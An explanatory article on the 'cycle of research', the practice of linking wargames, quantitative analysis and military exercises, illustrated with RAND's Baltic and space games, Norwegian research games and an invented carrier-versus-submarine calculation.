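# The cycle of research: linking wargames, exercises and quantitative analysis

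## What the cycle of research is

The cycle of research is a way of studying a military problem by repeatedly using wargames, mathematical analysis and exercises with real forces, with the results of each shaping the next. It comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre that works largely for the US Navy, and mainly from Peter Perla, who worked there for 47 years. Perla and Branting (1986) named the idea in *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*. Military planners still draw on it, although Ambler, Nix and Reese (2026) observe in *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs* that most people outside wargaming do not know it.

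The cycle of research is meant to help a peacetime navy judge how well it would fight, since every method of doing so leaves something out. A wargame records what one group of people chose on one occasion. As Perla and Barrett (1985) pointed out in *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses*, nobody can replay it and change only the dice, because the players will either be different people or know more than they did the first time. An analyst can run a mathematical model as often as necessary, but usually has to leave out most human choice to make it workable. An exercise puts real ships to sea, but it is expensive, and safety rules forbid some of what a commander would do in war. Perla and Branting complained that the Navy relied heavily on all three but too often treated them as separate trades, or even as rivals.

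### The three methods

Perla and Branting defined a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare, without actual military forces, in which the decisions of players on opposing sides affect events and events affect those decisions. They wrote that the key words are "players" and "decisions". The definition excludes a computer simulation that runs by itself, and a briefing in which officers talk through a scenario but their choices don't change what happens next.

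Perla and Branting took their description of analysis from Philip Morse and George Kimball, two pioneers of the field, who called it a scientific method that gives decision makers a quantitative basis for their decisions. Analysts build a mathematical model of a process, such as the detection of a submarine by sonar, take measurements to fill in its parameters, and then vary the parameters to see what matters. Although the mathematics may be objective, the choice of model, assumptions and parameters is subjective, and they warned that this makes it hard to apply what analysts learn about the model to the real world.

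Campaign analysis, the kind of analysis closest to a wargame, works out the expected course and losses of a whole campaign. The analyst sets out a sequence of engagements, calculates the expected outcome of each, and looks for changes in strategy or tactics that would give a more balanced result. The analyst repeats this with each revised sequence until both sides seem to be fighting about as well as they could, then runs the campaign to its end. On paper the product can look much like one playing of a wargame, but the analyst has made all the decisions beforehand, corrected the bad ones and averaged out luck. "There are no Chancellorsvilles in campaign analysis," Perla and Branting wrote, referring to the American Civil War battle in which Robert E. Lee divided his smaller army and beat a larger one.

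They define an exercise as any activity in which actual military forces operate in a simulated hostile environment. Exercises exist mainly to train people, so organisers often restrict what commanders may decide. *Gaming the GIG* (Perla, Lopez and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of the "hard deck" in the Navy's Top Gun air-combat exercises, an altitude limit on the pilots' manoeuvring. The two sides don't fire live weapons at each other, so someone has to estimate who would have hit whom. Exercises produce measurements, but Perla and Branting cautioned that the origins of the numbers can be hard to judge, and quoted a colleague's view that there was no known way to correct accurately for the artificialities.

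The table compares the methods much as the 1986 memorandum does. Perla and Branting did not give a cost for analysis, so the table's entry is based on a remark in the 1985 paper that it is easier to get numbers by running models in an office than by holding a game.

| | Wargame | Analysis | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it studies | Human decisions and the reasons for them | Physical quantities and processes | How real people and equipment carry out orders |
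| Cost | Fairly low: usually a few dozen people for a few days, plus planning and write-up | Office work with models | High: a major one takes thousands of people, with ships and aircraft, for up to several weeks |
| Time scale | Adjustable, faster or slower than real time | No running clock: the analyst recalculates a set sequence of events | Real time, apart from jumps between phases |
| Who takes part | Mainly officers, sometimes civilians in political roles | Mainly civilian analysts with military advice | Military personnel |
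| Kind of result | Qualitative: what players decided and why | Quantitative: expected losses and the factors that drive them | Quantitative: measures of performance, such as speed of execution |

According to Perla and Branting, an exercise costs several orders of magnitude more than a wargame on the same general topic, a factor of hundreds or more. A wargame's designers can also control how fast time passes. Ten days of a long war can pass in one day of play, or a training game can slow a missile attack down until the players understand it. A game can extend up to the level of presidents and ministers, while most large exercises stay at the level of ships and battle groups.

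All three methods share some weaknesses. No one is in danger, and players in a game know they will return to their normal posts within weeks. Many modern weapons had seen little combat by 1986, so all three methods used estimates of weapon performance that were based on little data.

### Tabletop exercises

The word "exercise" can be confusing because a tabletop exercise moves no forces. US emergency managers divide exercises into two types. *Continuum of Exercises*, training material from the federal disaster agency FEMA, classes seminars, workshops, tabletops and games as discussion-based, and drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises as operations-based. The California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* describes a tabletop exercise as an informal discussion of a simulated scenario among key staff, often held to assess plans and procedures. A game in the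 same scheme is more formal. It has rules and data, and often two or more teams, usually in competition.

Even in exercises, much of the activity can be simulated. The State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* explains that a functional exercise runs in real time and tests how managers direct and control a response, but usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment. The military equivalent is the command post exercise, which seldom sends ships to sea. Perla and Branting thought it often resembled a wargame with one player.

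The Pentagon uses "tabletop exercise" in yet another sense. According to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the term there typically means a structured wargame in which service members work through scenarios to find gaps in what their forces can do and discuss possible remedies. The same label therefore covers both a loose conversation and a kind of wargame. Perla and Branting's definition distinguishes the two by whether the participants' choices change what happens next. A wargame can still be conducted through discussion, and Perla and Barrett counted the "seminar game" as one. In it, opposing players discuss their moves and countermoves around a table, a control team assesses the results, and the players start their next move from there.

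In the cycle of research, though, any tabletop exercise counts as a game, because it yields evidence of what people say they would do. An exercise with real forces or systems tests whether their staff, networks or ships could do it.

### What each method supplies to the others

Games and analyses often use similar equations and are easy to confuse, but they differ in what people do with the results. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model gives each of ten separate attacks on a convoy a 30 per cent chance of sinking one ship. An analyst multiplies the two numbers and reports an expected loss of three ships. In a wargame, an umpire rolls dice for each attack. About three times in ten, the attacks will sink either fewer than two ships or more than four. The convoy commander must then decide whether to press on, turn back or ask for help. Perla and Branting expressed the difference as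 a rule that model results are inputs to a wargame but often the outputs of an analysis.

A wargame is therefore a poor source of numerical data. Perla and Barrett took this argument from Frederick Thompson, a CNA colleague, who made it in 1983. If a game's models are good, an analyst can get the same evidence more easily by running them in an office, and if they are poor or of unknown quality, the game's numbers may mislead. Perla and Barrett allowed that a game or series of games might occasionally use good models often enough in similar circumstances to produce useful figures as a by-product, but they did not think anyone should hold a game for that purpose.

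A game can give the analyst a better account of the people involved. Players may use their forces in ways the analyst never assumed, or object that no government would give the order on which a calculation depends. They also raise new questions and suggest changes to plans that a fleet could try out at sea. The analyst in turn gives the game physical data, such as how far a sensor reaches and how often a weapon works. Perla and Branting wrote that without such data, the players' decisions become too abstract and the organisers assume the effects instead of assessing them.

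An exercise informs both the analysis and the wargame. Crews at sea produce measurements to replace guesses in the model, and they may confirm or contradict an assumption on which the whole analysis rested. They also run into practical obstacles that neither the analyst nor the players had noticed. In *Rolling the Iron Dice*, Perla, Ewell and colleagues (2019) later described what each method contributes. Analysis helps people understand how effective weapons and concepts are, wargames help show how that understanding (and the mistakes in it) may influence what people do, and exercises and experiments help show how real people and systems perform. They suggested that all three are needed.

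### How the idea developed

The idea of the cycle came before its name. In the early 1980s wargaming was fashionable in the US defence community, and Perla and Barrett reported hearing the phrase "We proved that in the wargame" more and more often. The Director of Naval Warfare asked CNA for guidance. Perla had been observing the Global War Games, a series of very large strategic games at the Naval War College in Newport, and CNA traces his first reports on wargaming to that experience. The 1985 paper, the first in the series, already treated a wargame as a source of questions that exercises or analysis could often answer. It added that insights from a game can prompt more detailed quantitative work, the results of which can go into later games. In their February 1986 memorandum, Perla and Branting gave exercises equal standing with wargames and analysis and, on the last page of the text,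 called the arrangement a "cycle of research".

Perla included the idea in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), which is how most wargamers know it. The Tides of History's *Book Review The Art of Wargaming by Peter Perla* (2021) lists a full chapter in the book on integrating wargames with operations analysis and exercises. The phrase and the reasoning both appear in the memorandum, four years before the book, although Perla and his CNA colleagues wrote in 2019 that he first proposed the cycle in the book.

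Later versions add more kinds of evidence. The 2005 CNA paper, which draws on the book, adds historical research and the reconstruction of past events. An article on the cycle in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, includes data from experiments and weapons tests. *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (Perla, 2022) lists real-world operations and history alongside the original three. This addition is substantial because games, models and exercises are all simulations, whereas history and real operations provide evidence from actual events, though these seldom happened under the conditions a planner cares about.

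The 2022 article also proposes a parallel "cycle of learning". Perla first saw the cycle as a research tool, but came to believe that the same combination of methods could and should shape the education of officers and civilian officials. Wargaming would help structure their courses, so that students are inspired and instructed and then apply what they know. Roennfeldt (2022), in *Foreword to the Special Issue on Military Exercises and Wargaming*, which introduced the article, reports Perla's advice to treat research games and educational games as one activity. Roennfeldt adds that the armed forces need such methods more than other professions do, because a medical student can practise on patients but a cadet rarely gets to practise in a war.

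By then Perla's definition of a wargame had changed a little. In the version that Roennfeldt quotes, people make decisions in a synthetic environment of "competition or conflict", see the effects and react to them. The US military's current joint planning doctrine, which GAO quotes, uses almost the same terms. Both definitions can include rivalry short of war, which the 1986 definition did not obviously cover, since it referred to warfare.

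### Where the cycle starts, and what makes it a cycle

People often describe the cycle as if it began with a game, which raises questions that a model answers and an exercise then checks. That description is understandable, since CNA's one-page summary, *The Cycle of Research* (2021), lists wargames first. A speaker on a podcast from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also repeats what he calls the big cliché of the field, that wargaming is better at creating questions than answers.

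The order is not fixed. The illustration in the 1986 memorandum, about aircraft carriers facing Soviet submarines, starts with analysis and then moves to a game. Bartels (2017), in *Adding Shots on Target*, describes a more recent case from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. To find the conditions that favour deterrence, a team there had designed a game-theoretic model of conflict in space, one in which each side picks its moves in light of what the other may do. Writing a program to run thousands of cases would be expensive, so the team first held a short manual game with subject-matter experts to see whether people behaved as the model predicted. As predicted, the players escalated when they felt the need to look strong. They also took some actions to send a signal rather than for their military effect, a behaviour the designers had left out of the model.

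The cycle can equally start with an exercise. If a fleet finds that a manoeuvre takes twice as long as its plans allow, an analyst can correct a parameter and a game designer can give players a new constraint. The sensible starting point depends on whether people know least about their own choices, the physics, or the performance of their crews and equipment.

Bartels briefly defines the cycle as the use of several tools, with different strengths and weaknesses, to examine one problem from many angles. This describes the parts fairly, but it would also cover a game, a model and an exercise on the same subject whose teams never read each other's findings. Perla and Branting also wanted the findings from each tool to inform work with the others. In their account, the exercise leads to changes in the model's numbers and to topics for the next game, "thus continuing the cycle". The RAND case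 meets this standard because its designers saw the players signal in the game and concluded that the model had to include signalling.

A practical way to check whether two pieces of work form a cycle is to ask how the later one would have differed without the earlier one. If it would have been the same, they were separate studies. The Pentagon's usual procedure does not guarantee that one piece of work will influence the next. GAO found that the organisation running a wargame analyses the results and reports them to the sponsor, the office that requested and generally paid for the game, and that the sponsor may then use them at its discretion. Further games, models or exercises may follow, or the work may end with the report.

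## Getting testable questions out of a wargame

An expensive wargame can still leave analysts with nothing to test. In *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*, Compton (2019), a senior analyst at the Pentagon, complained of million-dollar games that produced such insights as "Cyber will be very important in future warfights". That statement doesn't specify a system, an attacker or an effect, so no model or exercise could produce evidence against it. Compton added that people often left such games full of enthusiasm, yet struggled to name one insight that was new to most of them.

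In 2017, Bartels set out five steps for getting from a game to useful further research: plan the follow-up before the game, look for surprises, write specific questions, choose a method for each, and change as little as possible between stages. The steps are professional advice from Bartels's own practice as a game designer, and nobody has compared projects that followed them with projects that didn't.

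### Planning the follow-up before the game

Designers and sponsors should work out in advance how a game will connect to other research. Sometimes they can name the next study. For example, an office that wants technology to solve a tactical problem can use a game to pick out candidate technologies, and set aside time to model the most promising ones. When nobody can predict what the question will be, Bartels advises writing contracts and budgets that allow for short follow-on tasks, so that the team can pursue it when it appears.

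Some Pentagon studies run the games and the analysis together. Compton describes six-month studies in which teams played as many as five purpose-built games a total of 20 to 30 times. Meanwhile, analysts ran models to test the games' assumptions.

The sponsor's opening question also affects what a game can produce. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises that broad, open questions are likely to generate areas for future analysis, while more focused ones often generate specific hypotheses. Many sponsors are unsure what they want. A review of 12 past exercises and games at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) found that many had unclear, ambiguous or conflicting aims (Fridheim, 2022, *Wargaming Dos and Don'ts*). One ministry wanted a one-day game to develop its working methods, prepare its staff for an international exercise and practise its crisis procedures.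 The schedule broke down in less than 20 minutes as one player after another asked for more time.

For games that will inform real decisions, Fridheim recommends a short data collection and analysis plan. It states the purpose of the game, the insights the team will look for, any hypotheses to check and anything that might spoil the data. A lead analyst is responsible for the plan. Fridheim also warns against the common habit of giving the note-taking to the newest recruits, because many of them get lost in the players' acronyms.

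### Looking for surprises

People who have taken part in a successful game often describe an "a-ha moment", which Bartels explains as a gap between what someone expected and what happened. Players bring their own mental model of the problem, and designers build another into the game. A surprise means that one of the two is incomplete. In RAND's space game, the designers' model left out signalling. In RAND's games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, the players' model was incomplete. They repeatedly realised that the Baltic capitals are so close to the Russian border that NATO would need forces in place before a war began.

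Analysts can use a surprise in a wargame to decide what to investigate next. When a game goes as expected, it is harder to know whether the players learned something about the problem or acted out what they already believed.

To recognise a surprise, the team needs a record of what people expected, because players can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they saw the result coming. Bartels asks for detailed notes on what players and designers thought beforehand and how the game changed their minds. A simple way to record expectations is to have everyone write a few lines before the first move on what they expect each side to do and how they think the game will end. The analyst can then compare these notes with the record of play.

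Some surprises come from the game itself, for example from an unusually bold player, a lucky roll of the dice or a rule that nobody thought through. The analyst should write down these possible explanations too, while people still remember the details.

### Confirmatory and exploratory questions

A confirmatory question is whether something seen in a game also holds in the real world. Analysts always have reason to ask this, because any of the game's simplifications might have produced the result. The players are often not the real decision-makers, and the game leaves out parts of the environment and layers of bureaucracy. If the enemy team makes a surprising but advantageous move, an analyst can look for evidence of it in the real opponent's doctrine and past behaviour, or ask a larger group of experts how likely it is.

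An exploratory question is about whether the result also appears under other conditions. A new technology might solve a problem in one part of the world and be of little use in another. Bartels's example is a series of RAND games that helped build a framework describing the roles of different organisations in cyber-security. The designers varied the players' backgrounds and the problems they faced so that the framework would suit a wide range of incidents.

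Bartels warns that confusing the two kinds of question causes trouble. People who treat exploratory work as confirmation may stop looking before they understand the problem. For instance, a team might play one scenario with three groups, get the same result each time and present it as a fact about war, even though all three groups used the same map, rules and forces. The opposite mistake leads to unfocused analysis. A team that set out to check whether a port could reopen within two days might keep adding other ports and enemies, and finish without an answer about the first port.

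Compton's example of a vague finding, "Cyber will be very important", can be turned into a testable claim if someone took good notes during the game. Suppose, to invent some details, that an attack in the game shut down a port's cargo-tracking system, and the players held back an armoured brigade's equipment for three days because they didn't know what was on which ship. The finding could then become: "If an attack shuts down the port's cargo-tracking system for 48 hours, the brigade's equipment will leave at least three days late, even if staff switch to paper records."

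This claim is worth testing because it could be false. The confirmatory question is whether staff at the real port would take that long. An exploratory question is whether a similar attack would delay an airlift as much. If the notes contain only a general impression that cyber mattered, nobody can write either question afterwards.

### Choosing a method and keeping a question log

The method depends on the kind of question. For a confirmatory question, an analyst might run a model many times to see whether the game's result was typical or extreme. A study of how an organisation has made decisions in the past can show whether the players behaved as that organisation has. A military exercise can provide data on how real forces would carry out an idea from the game.

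For an exploratory question, Bartels suggests repeating the game or study with one important difference, such as a new opponent, a new theatre or a different mix of forces. If the team changes several things at once, it can't tell which of them altered the result, which is the reason for the fifth step. Some changes are unavoidable. A game repeated a year later may need new players, an updated scenario and corrected rules, and a team moving from a game to a model may have to replace a human decision-maker with a formula. Bartels advises teams to minimize changes that the research question doesn't require, and to document them openly so that the sponsor can judge whether the comparison is fair.

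A question log gives the team one place to record all this. The entry below continues the invented port example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | After an attack shut down the port's cargo-tracking system, the players held the brigade's equipment for three days. In their notes before the game, they had expected a delay of a few hours. |
| Assumption behind it | Port staff can't identify and release cargo without the system. The umpire decided this without any data. |
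| Claim | If the system is down for 48 hours, the equipment will leave at least three days late, even if staff use paper records. |
| Evidence that would count against it | With the system off for 48 hours, staff using paper records get the equipment out less than three days late. |
| Method | A model of cargo movements that uses the port's own records, followed by a trial with port staff |
| Person responsible | A named logistics analyst |
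| Date due | 1 March, six weeks before the next game |

The entry about the assumption matters because the players were reacting to the umpire's ruling. If the team played the game again with the same ruling, it might well see the same delay and learn nothing more about the port. Before anyone runs the test, the team should also decide what result would count against the claim. Otherwise someone could present a half-day delay as proof that cyber attacks slow deployments. The due date leaves the designers time to use the answer in the next game.

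### RAND's Baltic games

RAND's Baltic games began with a discussion among three RAND employees after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. They asked what would happen if Russia attacked NATO's eastern flank. According to Regnier's *Preparing for War*, they first thought NATO would easily counter the attack, but they could find no accurate assessment in the literature. Regnier's source is a 2021 interview with a RAND researcher, and a note written in 2014 would be stronger evidence of what the three expected.

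Shlapak and Johnson used a game in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* because existing models were a poor fit for a war in which small, scattered forces would manoeuvre across open country. There was also little to indicate what plan either side would follow, so experts had to work out plans by playing. The map was divided into hexagons 10 kilometres across, with counters for battalions and air squadrons. The rules and combat tables drew partly on earlier modelling. In the game, about 27 Russian battalions attacked after NATO had received roughly a week's warning. Across multiple games with different players, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both between 36 and 60 hours after the fighting started.

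The team then looked for a NATO force that could prevent such a quick defeat. It found that about seven brigades, including three heavy armoured ones, might be enough if they had air and artillery support and were ready when the war began. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) adds that the team tested this larger NATO force against a Russian one 60 to 80 per cent bigger than before. Both sides' forces had therefore changed, which Bartels would later advise against. The larger Russian force made NATO's task harder, so it strengthens the conclusion that the extra brigades would help. But the comparison can't show the minimum number of brigades NATO would have needed against the original Russian force.

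This work was mainly exploratory. Mueller and colleagues wrote that the purpose was to "explore, develop, test, and refine concepts". Regnier counts 24 runs. Repeating the game with different players helped show that the result didn't depend on one team's choices, but couldn't test the assumptions the runs shared. For example, none of the games that Shlapak and Johnson reported included nuclear weapons.

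Officials nevertheless quoted the results as if they were established facts. Regnier describes a congressional hearing in February 2016 where a speaker cited the 60 hours and asked how to meet the recommendation for seven brigades. Shlapak and Johnson had encouraged this reading by calling their findings "unambiguous".

Kofman (2016), in *Fixing NATO Deterrence in the East*, objected that the wargame's sweeping conclusions rested on one version of the war. Kofman thought Russia would probably bring a force several times larger, and that it could advance through Belarus to Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, to cut off NATO's troops instead of racing for the capitals. These objections are exploratory because they concern what would happen with a different force or route. Mueller and colleagues replied that several Russian teams had chosen something similar to the Kaliningrad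 plan, along with operations further north. This is a good answer about the route, but it is less convincing about the size of the force, because an increase of 60 to 80 per cent falls well short of the increase Kofman expected.

The confirmatory work came later. Bartels reports that the games helped identify which parts of the problem deserved closer study, and that technical analyses of specific capabilities followed. RAND also published an assessment of nonstrategic nuclear options for deterring an attack on the Baltic states, a subject the first games had left out.

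One important confirmatory question was whether the Russian army could supply such a rapid advance. Regnier cites another analyst, Vershinin, who objected that the game omitted the halts Russian troops would need because they depend so heavily on railways. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine provided some real-world evidence. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, who had worked on the Baltic games and similar ones, compared them with the war in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023). They found that supply problems had affected the Russian army from very early in the war, which raised doubts about a quick advance to the Baltic capitals.

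The war in Ukraine doesn't settle the question, however. Russia had expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and hadn't prepared for a hard fight, whereas the games assumed that it would prepare more seriously for a war with NATO. Distance matters too, because RAND found that the Russian army became more vulnerable to attacks on its supplies when it had to move them long distances over land. By road, Tallinn is about 200 kilometres from the Russian border and Riga between 210 and 275. A more specific question is whether those distances are long enough to make Russian supplies similarly vulnerable.

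### Four Norwegian games

Analysts can also use games to find out what they don't know. *Wargaming for the Purpose of Knowledge Development* (Vatne, Guttelvik and colleagues, 2022) describes four games that FFI held for this purpose. FFI's scenarios had traditionally dealt with direct attacks on Norway, and mostly with what Norwegian forces would do without major allied help or before it arrived. The analysts knew they understood allied operations poorly, but didn't know exactly where the gaps were.

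The first game was very loose. Teams announced their moves, everyone discussed them, and the organisers used their own judgement to decide the results. The game was hard to play because the organisers had left important conditions undefined. They hadn't said what Sweden and Finland, which were not then in NATO, would do, and nobody played those countries. Vatne and colleagues suspect that the organisers had assumed both would side with Norway. Access to Swedish and Finnish territory and airspace would have given the allies many more options, so the players couldn't sensibly choose a plan without knowing whether they would have it. Afterwards the team listed the conditions it needed to state in future, including each side's goals, public opinion and conflicts elsewhere.

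The next three games had more structure, and one team now played Sweden and Finland. Teams wrote down their moves and explained why they should work, and the others argued for or against them. In combat, umpires estimated the probability of each outcome and rolled dice. The participants, most of whom were civilian analysts, discovered that they didn't really understand how aircraft carrier groups operate or how an amphibious assault to recapture territory works. They were also unsure about the range of some aircraft and the effect of missile attacks on defended airbases.

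The games also showed that FFI needed more scenarios in which Norway becomes involved in a war between its allies and another great power even though nobody has attacked Norwegian territory or forces. Vatne and colleagues report that they have since developed ways to include such scenarios.

After each game the team listed topics to investigate before the next one. Some were questions of the form "How does X work?", which the team could answer from books, with short fact sheets or by inviting an expert to give a briefing. Others needed further analysis, such as a model or simulation of one small part of the scenario. Sorting the questions saves effort because a team doesn't need to build a model for facts it can look up, such as an aircraft's range.

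Surprisingly, the players rarely started the combat that the organisers wanted to study, and this problem remained unresolved. In two games the organisers introduced "rogue" submarines near the other side's bases to provoke a fight. In the last game they tried a missing submarine, and the opposing sides worked together to find it.

Vatne and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem with the games. Several players were used to crisis-management games, and the organisers had given them political goals along with detailed lists of military forces. That may well be the explanation, but real governments might also try hard to avoid a war in the far north. A question log should include both possibilities. One way to investigate would be to repeat the game with the same scenario and goals but with players from different backgrounds.

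There was already some evidence that the choice of players mattered. Some players were much more willing than others to strike first, and because the organisers shuffled the teams between games, this significantly affected events. Vatne and colleagues therefore warn against generalising from a single game. When they wrote the paper, they had not yet revised their estimates of what Norway's forces would need. They saw the four games as preparation for later games with outside experts, which would contribute to that revision.

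## Testing the questions with models and returning to the game

Analysts can use models to answer many of the questions a wargame raises, and the answers should change the next game. Perla and Branting ended their 1986 memorandum with the example of whether US aircraft carriers could operate usefully in a particular area against Soviet submarines. They described what an analysis, a game and an exercise would each add, but gave no figures, so the ones below are imaginary.

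### A carrier group and submarines

Suppose the carriers have two layers of protection. Far out, a barrier of aircraft, ships and submarines across the enemy's route destroys each attacking submarine with probability 0.4. Defences close to the carriers then destroy each survivor with probability 0.5. The analyst wants to know the probability that an attacking submarine is destroyed before it fires at a carrier. Six in ten get through the barrier and half of those get through the close defences, so 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 per cent, survive to fire and 70 per cent are destroyed first.

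Perla and Branting wanted civilian decision-makers in the game as well as naval commanders, partly because politics could affect the rules of engagement. In this imaginary game, the players playing political leaders forbid the barrier. Nobody has fired a shot yet, and they fear that sinking a submarine far from the carriers would start the war. Only the close defences remain, so the figure falls to 50 per cent. The analyst could have calculated this in seconds, but had no reason to remove the barrier until the players forbade it.

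The Navy then holds an exercise in which some of its own submarines play the enemy. The close defences stop only 35 per cent of them, because crews take longer to identify a contact than the analyst had assumed. Exercise data have limits, but this figure replaces a guess. When the analyst puts it in the model, 35 per cent of submarines are destroyed before firing if there is no barrier, and 61 per cent if there is one (1 − (0.6 × 0.65)).

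| Close defences kill | Barrier | Submarines killed before firing | Chance that at least one of four fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (first estimate) | Allowed | 70% | 76% |
| 50% (first estimate) | Forbidden | 50% | 94% |
| 35% (from the exercise) | Allowed | 61% | 86% |
| 35% (from the exercise) | Forbidden | 35% | 98% |

The last column is calculated for four attacking submarines, assuming that the fate of one doesn't affect the others. Even in the best case, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of them fires at a carrier. An admiral might find that figure more useful than the 70 per cent.

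The barrier was worth 20 percentage points when the leaders forbade it and is now worth 26. The designers of the next game should therefore keep the scenario and change the figure for the close defences. They should ask the political players whether they would still forbid the barrier knowing that about two-thirds of the submarines would get to fire, and what event would make them lift the ban. The players commanding the carriers have to decide whether to enter the area at all without the barrier. The Soviet players may send more submarines if they expect no barrier.

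The analyst also has to check the model's assumption that the two layers are independent, because a contact at the barrier might warn the crews further in. If the Navy measured the 35 per cent with a barrier in place, the close defences could do worse without one.

### The model-game-model sequence

The part of the cycle that doesn't need real forces has a name of its own, "model-game-model". Davis (2017), in *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis*, a RAND working paper, applied it to planning for a crisis on the Korean peninsula. The steps are:

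1. Build a first model from existing theory.
2. Design a game to explore qualitative matters, such as what options people see, how they judge them and what they are unsure about.
3. Play the game. The Korean one took place in Seoul.
4. Compare the play with the model, and add the options and considerations that the model lacked.
5. Start again with the richer model.

The Seoul game confirmed many aspects of the model and also revealed shortcomings, which the team corrected. Davis counted this as one cycle and planned more. The shortcomings are probably stronger evidence than the confirmations, because designers who start from a model may steer players towards the choices it already includes, making some agreement likely. Such steering can't easily explain an option that players raised and the model didn't have.

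Bartels, apparently describing the same work, says that a RAND team used a series of workshops and wargames to refine a model of escalation in Korea. Bartels considered the result far more credible than the initial sketch would have been, but was judging how the team built the model, since nobody had compared its forecasts with a real crisis.

The model-game-model sequence suits problems that analysts already know a good deal about and have modeled, but where they may have missed some of the issues and options that real decision-makers would consider. Davis recommends other approaches when no good model exists, when the aim is to find entirely new ideas, or when the people affected need to help build the model from the start. RAND's Baltic team, for example, could not have begun with a model because the existing ones fitted the problem badly. Davis (2022), in *An Analysis-Centric View of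 Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, describes model-game-model as an important way to connect games to other analysis, but not the only one.

### When a short manual game is cheaper than code

RAND's space team tried its model out on people before paying for a program. The team expected players to become more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage. A few experts around a table could show whether that was plausible, and they also pointed out that signalling was missing.

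This work seems to have led to a program called Gaming Investment in Space Technology (GIST). Alkire, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Assessments of Space Mission Assurance*, describe it as a game between two computer players that typically covers ten years in one-day steps. In peacetime, each side tries to increase its military power from space, its political standing and its lead in anti-satellite weapons. In war, each also tries to lengthen the periods in which it can use space for military purposes and shorten the opponent's. A player can attack, defend, invest in satellites, weapons or intelligence, or signal its intentions. If this is the model that Bartels described, the experts' behaviour in the manual game became one of the program's standard moves.

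Changing a list of moves on paper takes little work. If the team had already written the program, it would have had to add code for signalling, decide how the other side responds to it and run the cases again. A manual game is therefore worth the effort when the main doubt is about a few human choices that the program would repeat thousands of times. It can show that an option is missing, but a handful of players can't show how often real governments would choose it.

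Writing code is more worthwhile when people already agree on the choices and want to know the size of an effect. War on the Rocks likewise advises decision-makers to use a method other than a wargame when they want a figure. Even then, the tool can be simple. A wargamer on the IDA podcast said that the best tool for a wargame is dice, and that designers are often pressured to use very large models. These models are sometimes useful for analysis after the game or for supplying events during it, but at other times a spreadsheet and some twenty-sided dice are enough.

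### How much detail to put in the model

The later history of the space model shows that detail can require a lot of computing. The model's designers wanted to answer broad questions. *Exploring Space Deterrence* (Langeland, 2019) gives the example of whether large investments in tracking objects in space would help a country defend itself there. According to Alkire and colleagues, the program can help with such choices, including whether to spend more on tracking or on anti-satellite weapons. It is not suitable for comparing detailed technical designs, and it takes a great deal of computing.

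In *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict*, Triezenberg, Langeland and Downing (2022) used a complex version with artificial intelligence methods. They found, for example, that better defences against one type of attack changed the adversary's tactics but not its strategy, because the adversary could switch to the next best combination of weapon and target. They found three patterns among the games in which deterrence failed without total destruction. In the first, attacks in space began at least two years before the war on the ground. In the second, both sides held back until the ground war was about to start or had just started, and then mainly attacked each other's weapons. In the third, attacks came well after the ground war had begun.

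The team often couldn't tell why one pattern appeared instead of another, because the complexity that made the games richer also made it harder to isolate the conditions behind each result. Triezenberg and colleagues recommended asking narrower questions, and using a similar but simpler model to study how each side's uncertainty about the other affects a conflict.

An analyst can decide whether to include a detail by asking whether a plausible change in it could change the answer to the question. The carrier model's two probabilities are enough to show how much a ban on the barrier matters. To help the Navy choose between two sonars, the analyst would need to break the 0.35 down into separate probabilities for detection, identification and attack. Adding these to the first model would have slowed it down without showing that political leaders might forbid the barrier.

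A team can also keep two models for different purposes. Alkire and colleagues compare the space program with another RAND model, the Defense Space Analysis Tool, a spreadsheet with some scripts. An analyst works through attacks, defences and counterattacks by hand and scores each combination for effectiveness, feasibility, political cost and risk of escalation. The tool runs quickly, but it doesn't model time, so it can't show the effects of ten years of investment.

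### Carrying a human decision into a model

A modeller often has to represent a person's decisions with a formula, and some prefer to leave those decisions out. Davis (2010) argued in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* that models should include such "soft factors", although critics think they make the work less rigorous. In the carrier example, leaving politics out would mean assuming that leaders always allow the barrier, which is a strong assumption, and the game has already produced evidence against it.

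The simplest method is to run the model once for each answer the person might give. Alkire and colleagues recommend this for deterrence in space. An analyst who doesn't know whether an enemy would attack the satellites used to command nuclear forces can calculate the result both ways instead of predicting the enemy's choice. For the carriers, the two runs give 35 and 61 per cent. If the operation looks worthwhile at both figures, or at neither, the Navy doesn't need to know what the leaders would decide.

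Sometimes the timing of a decision matters more than the decision itself. Suppose the political players in the second game allow the barrier only after an enemy submarine has come within a certain distance of the carriers. If half of the attackers have passed the barrier's planned position by then, the barrier helps only against the other half, and the overall figure is halfway between 35 and 61, or 48 per cent. The analyst has turned the players' conversation into a number from 0 to 100 per cent, which is the share of submarines still to cross when permission comes.

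An analyst who faces many uncertainties can use robust decision-making, which means running each of the decision-maker's options through a large number of possible cases and then looking for what the failures have in common. In a small version for the carriers, the Navy can afford to raise the kill probability of either the barrier or the close defences by 0.1. If leaders allow the barrier, improving it raises the overall figure from 61 to 67.5 per cent, and improving the close defences raises it to 67. If they forbid the barrier, improving it has no effect, but improving the close defences raises the figure from 35 to 45 per cent. The close defences are the safer investment because choosing them loses only half a percentage point if the barrier is allowed and gains ten if it is forbidden.

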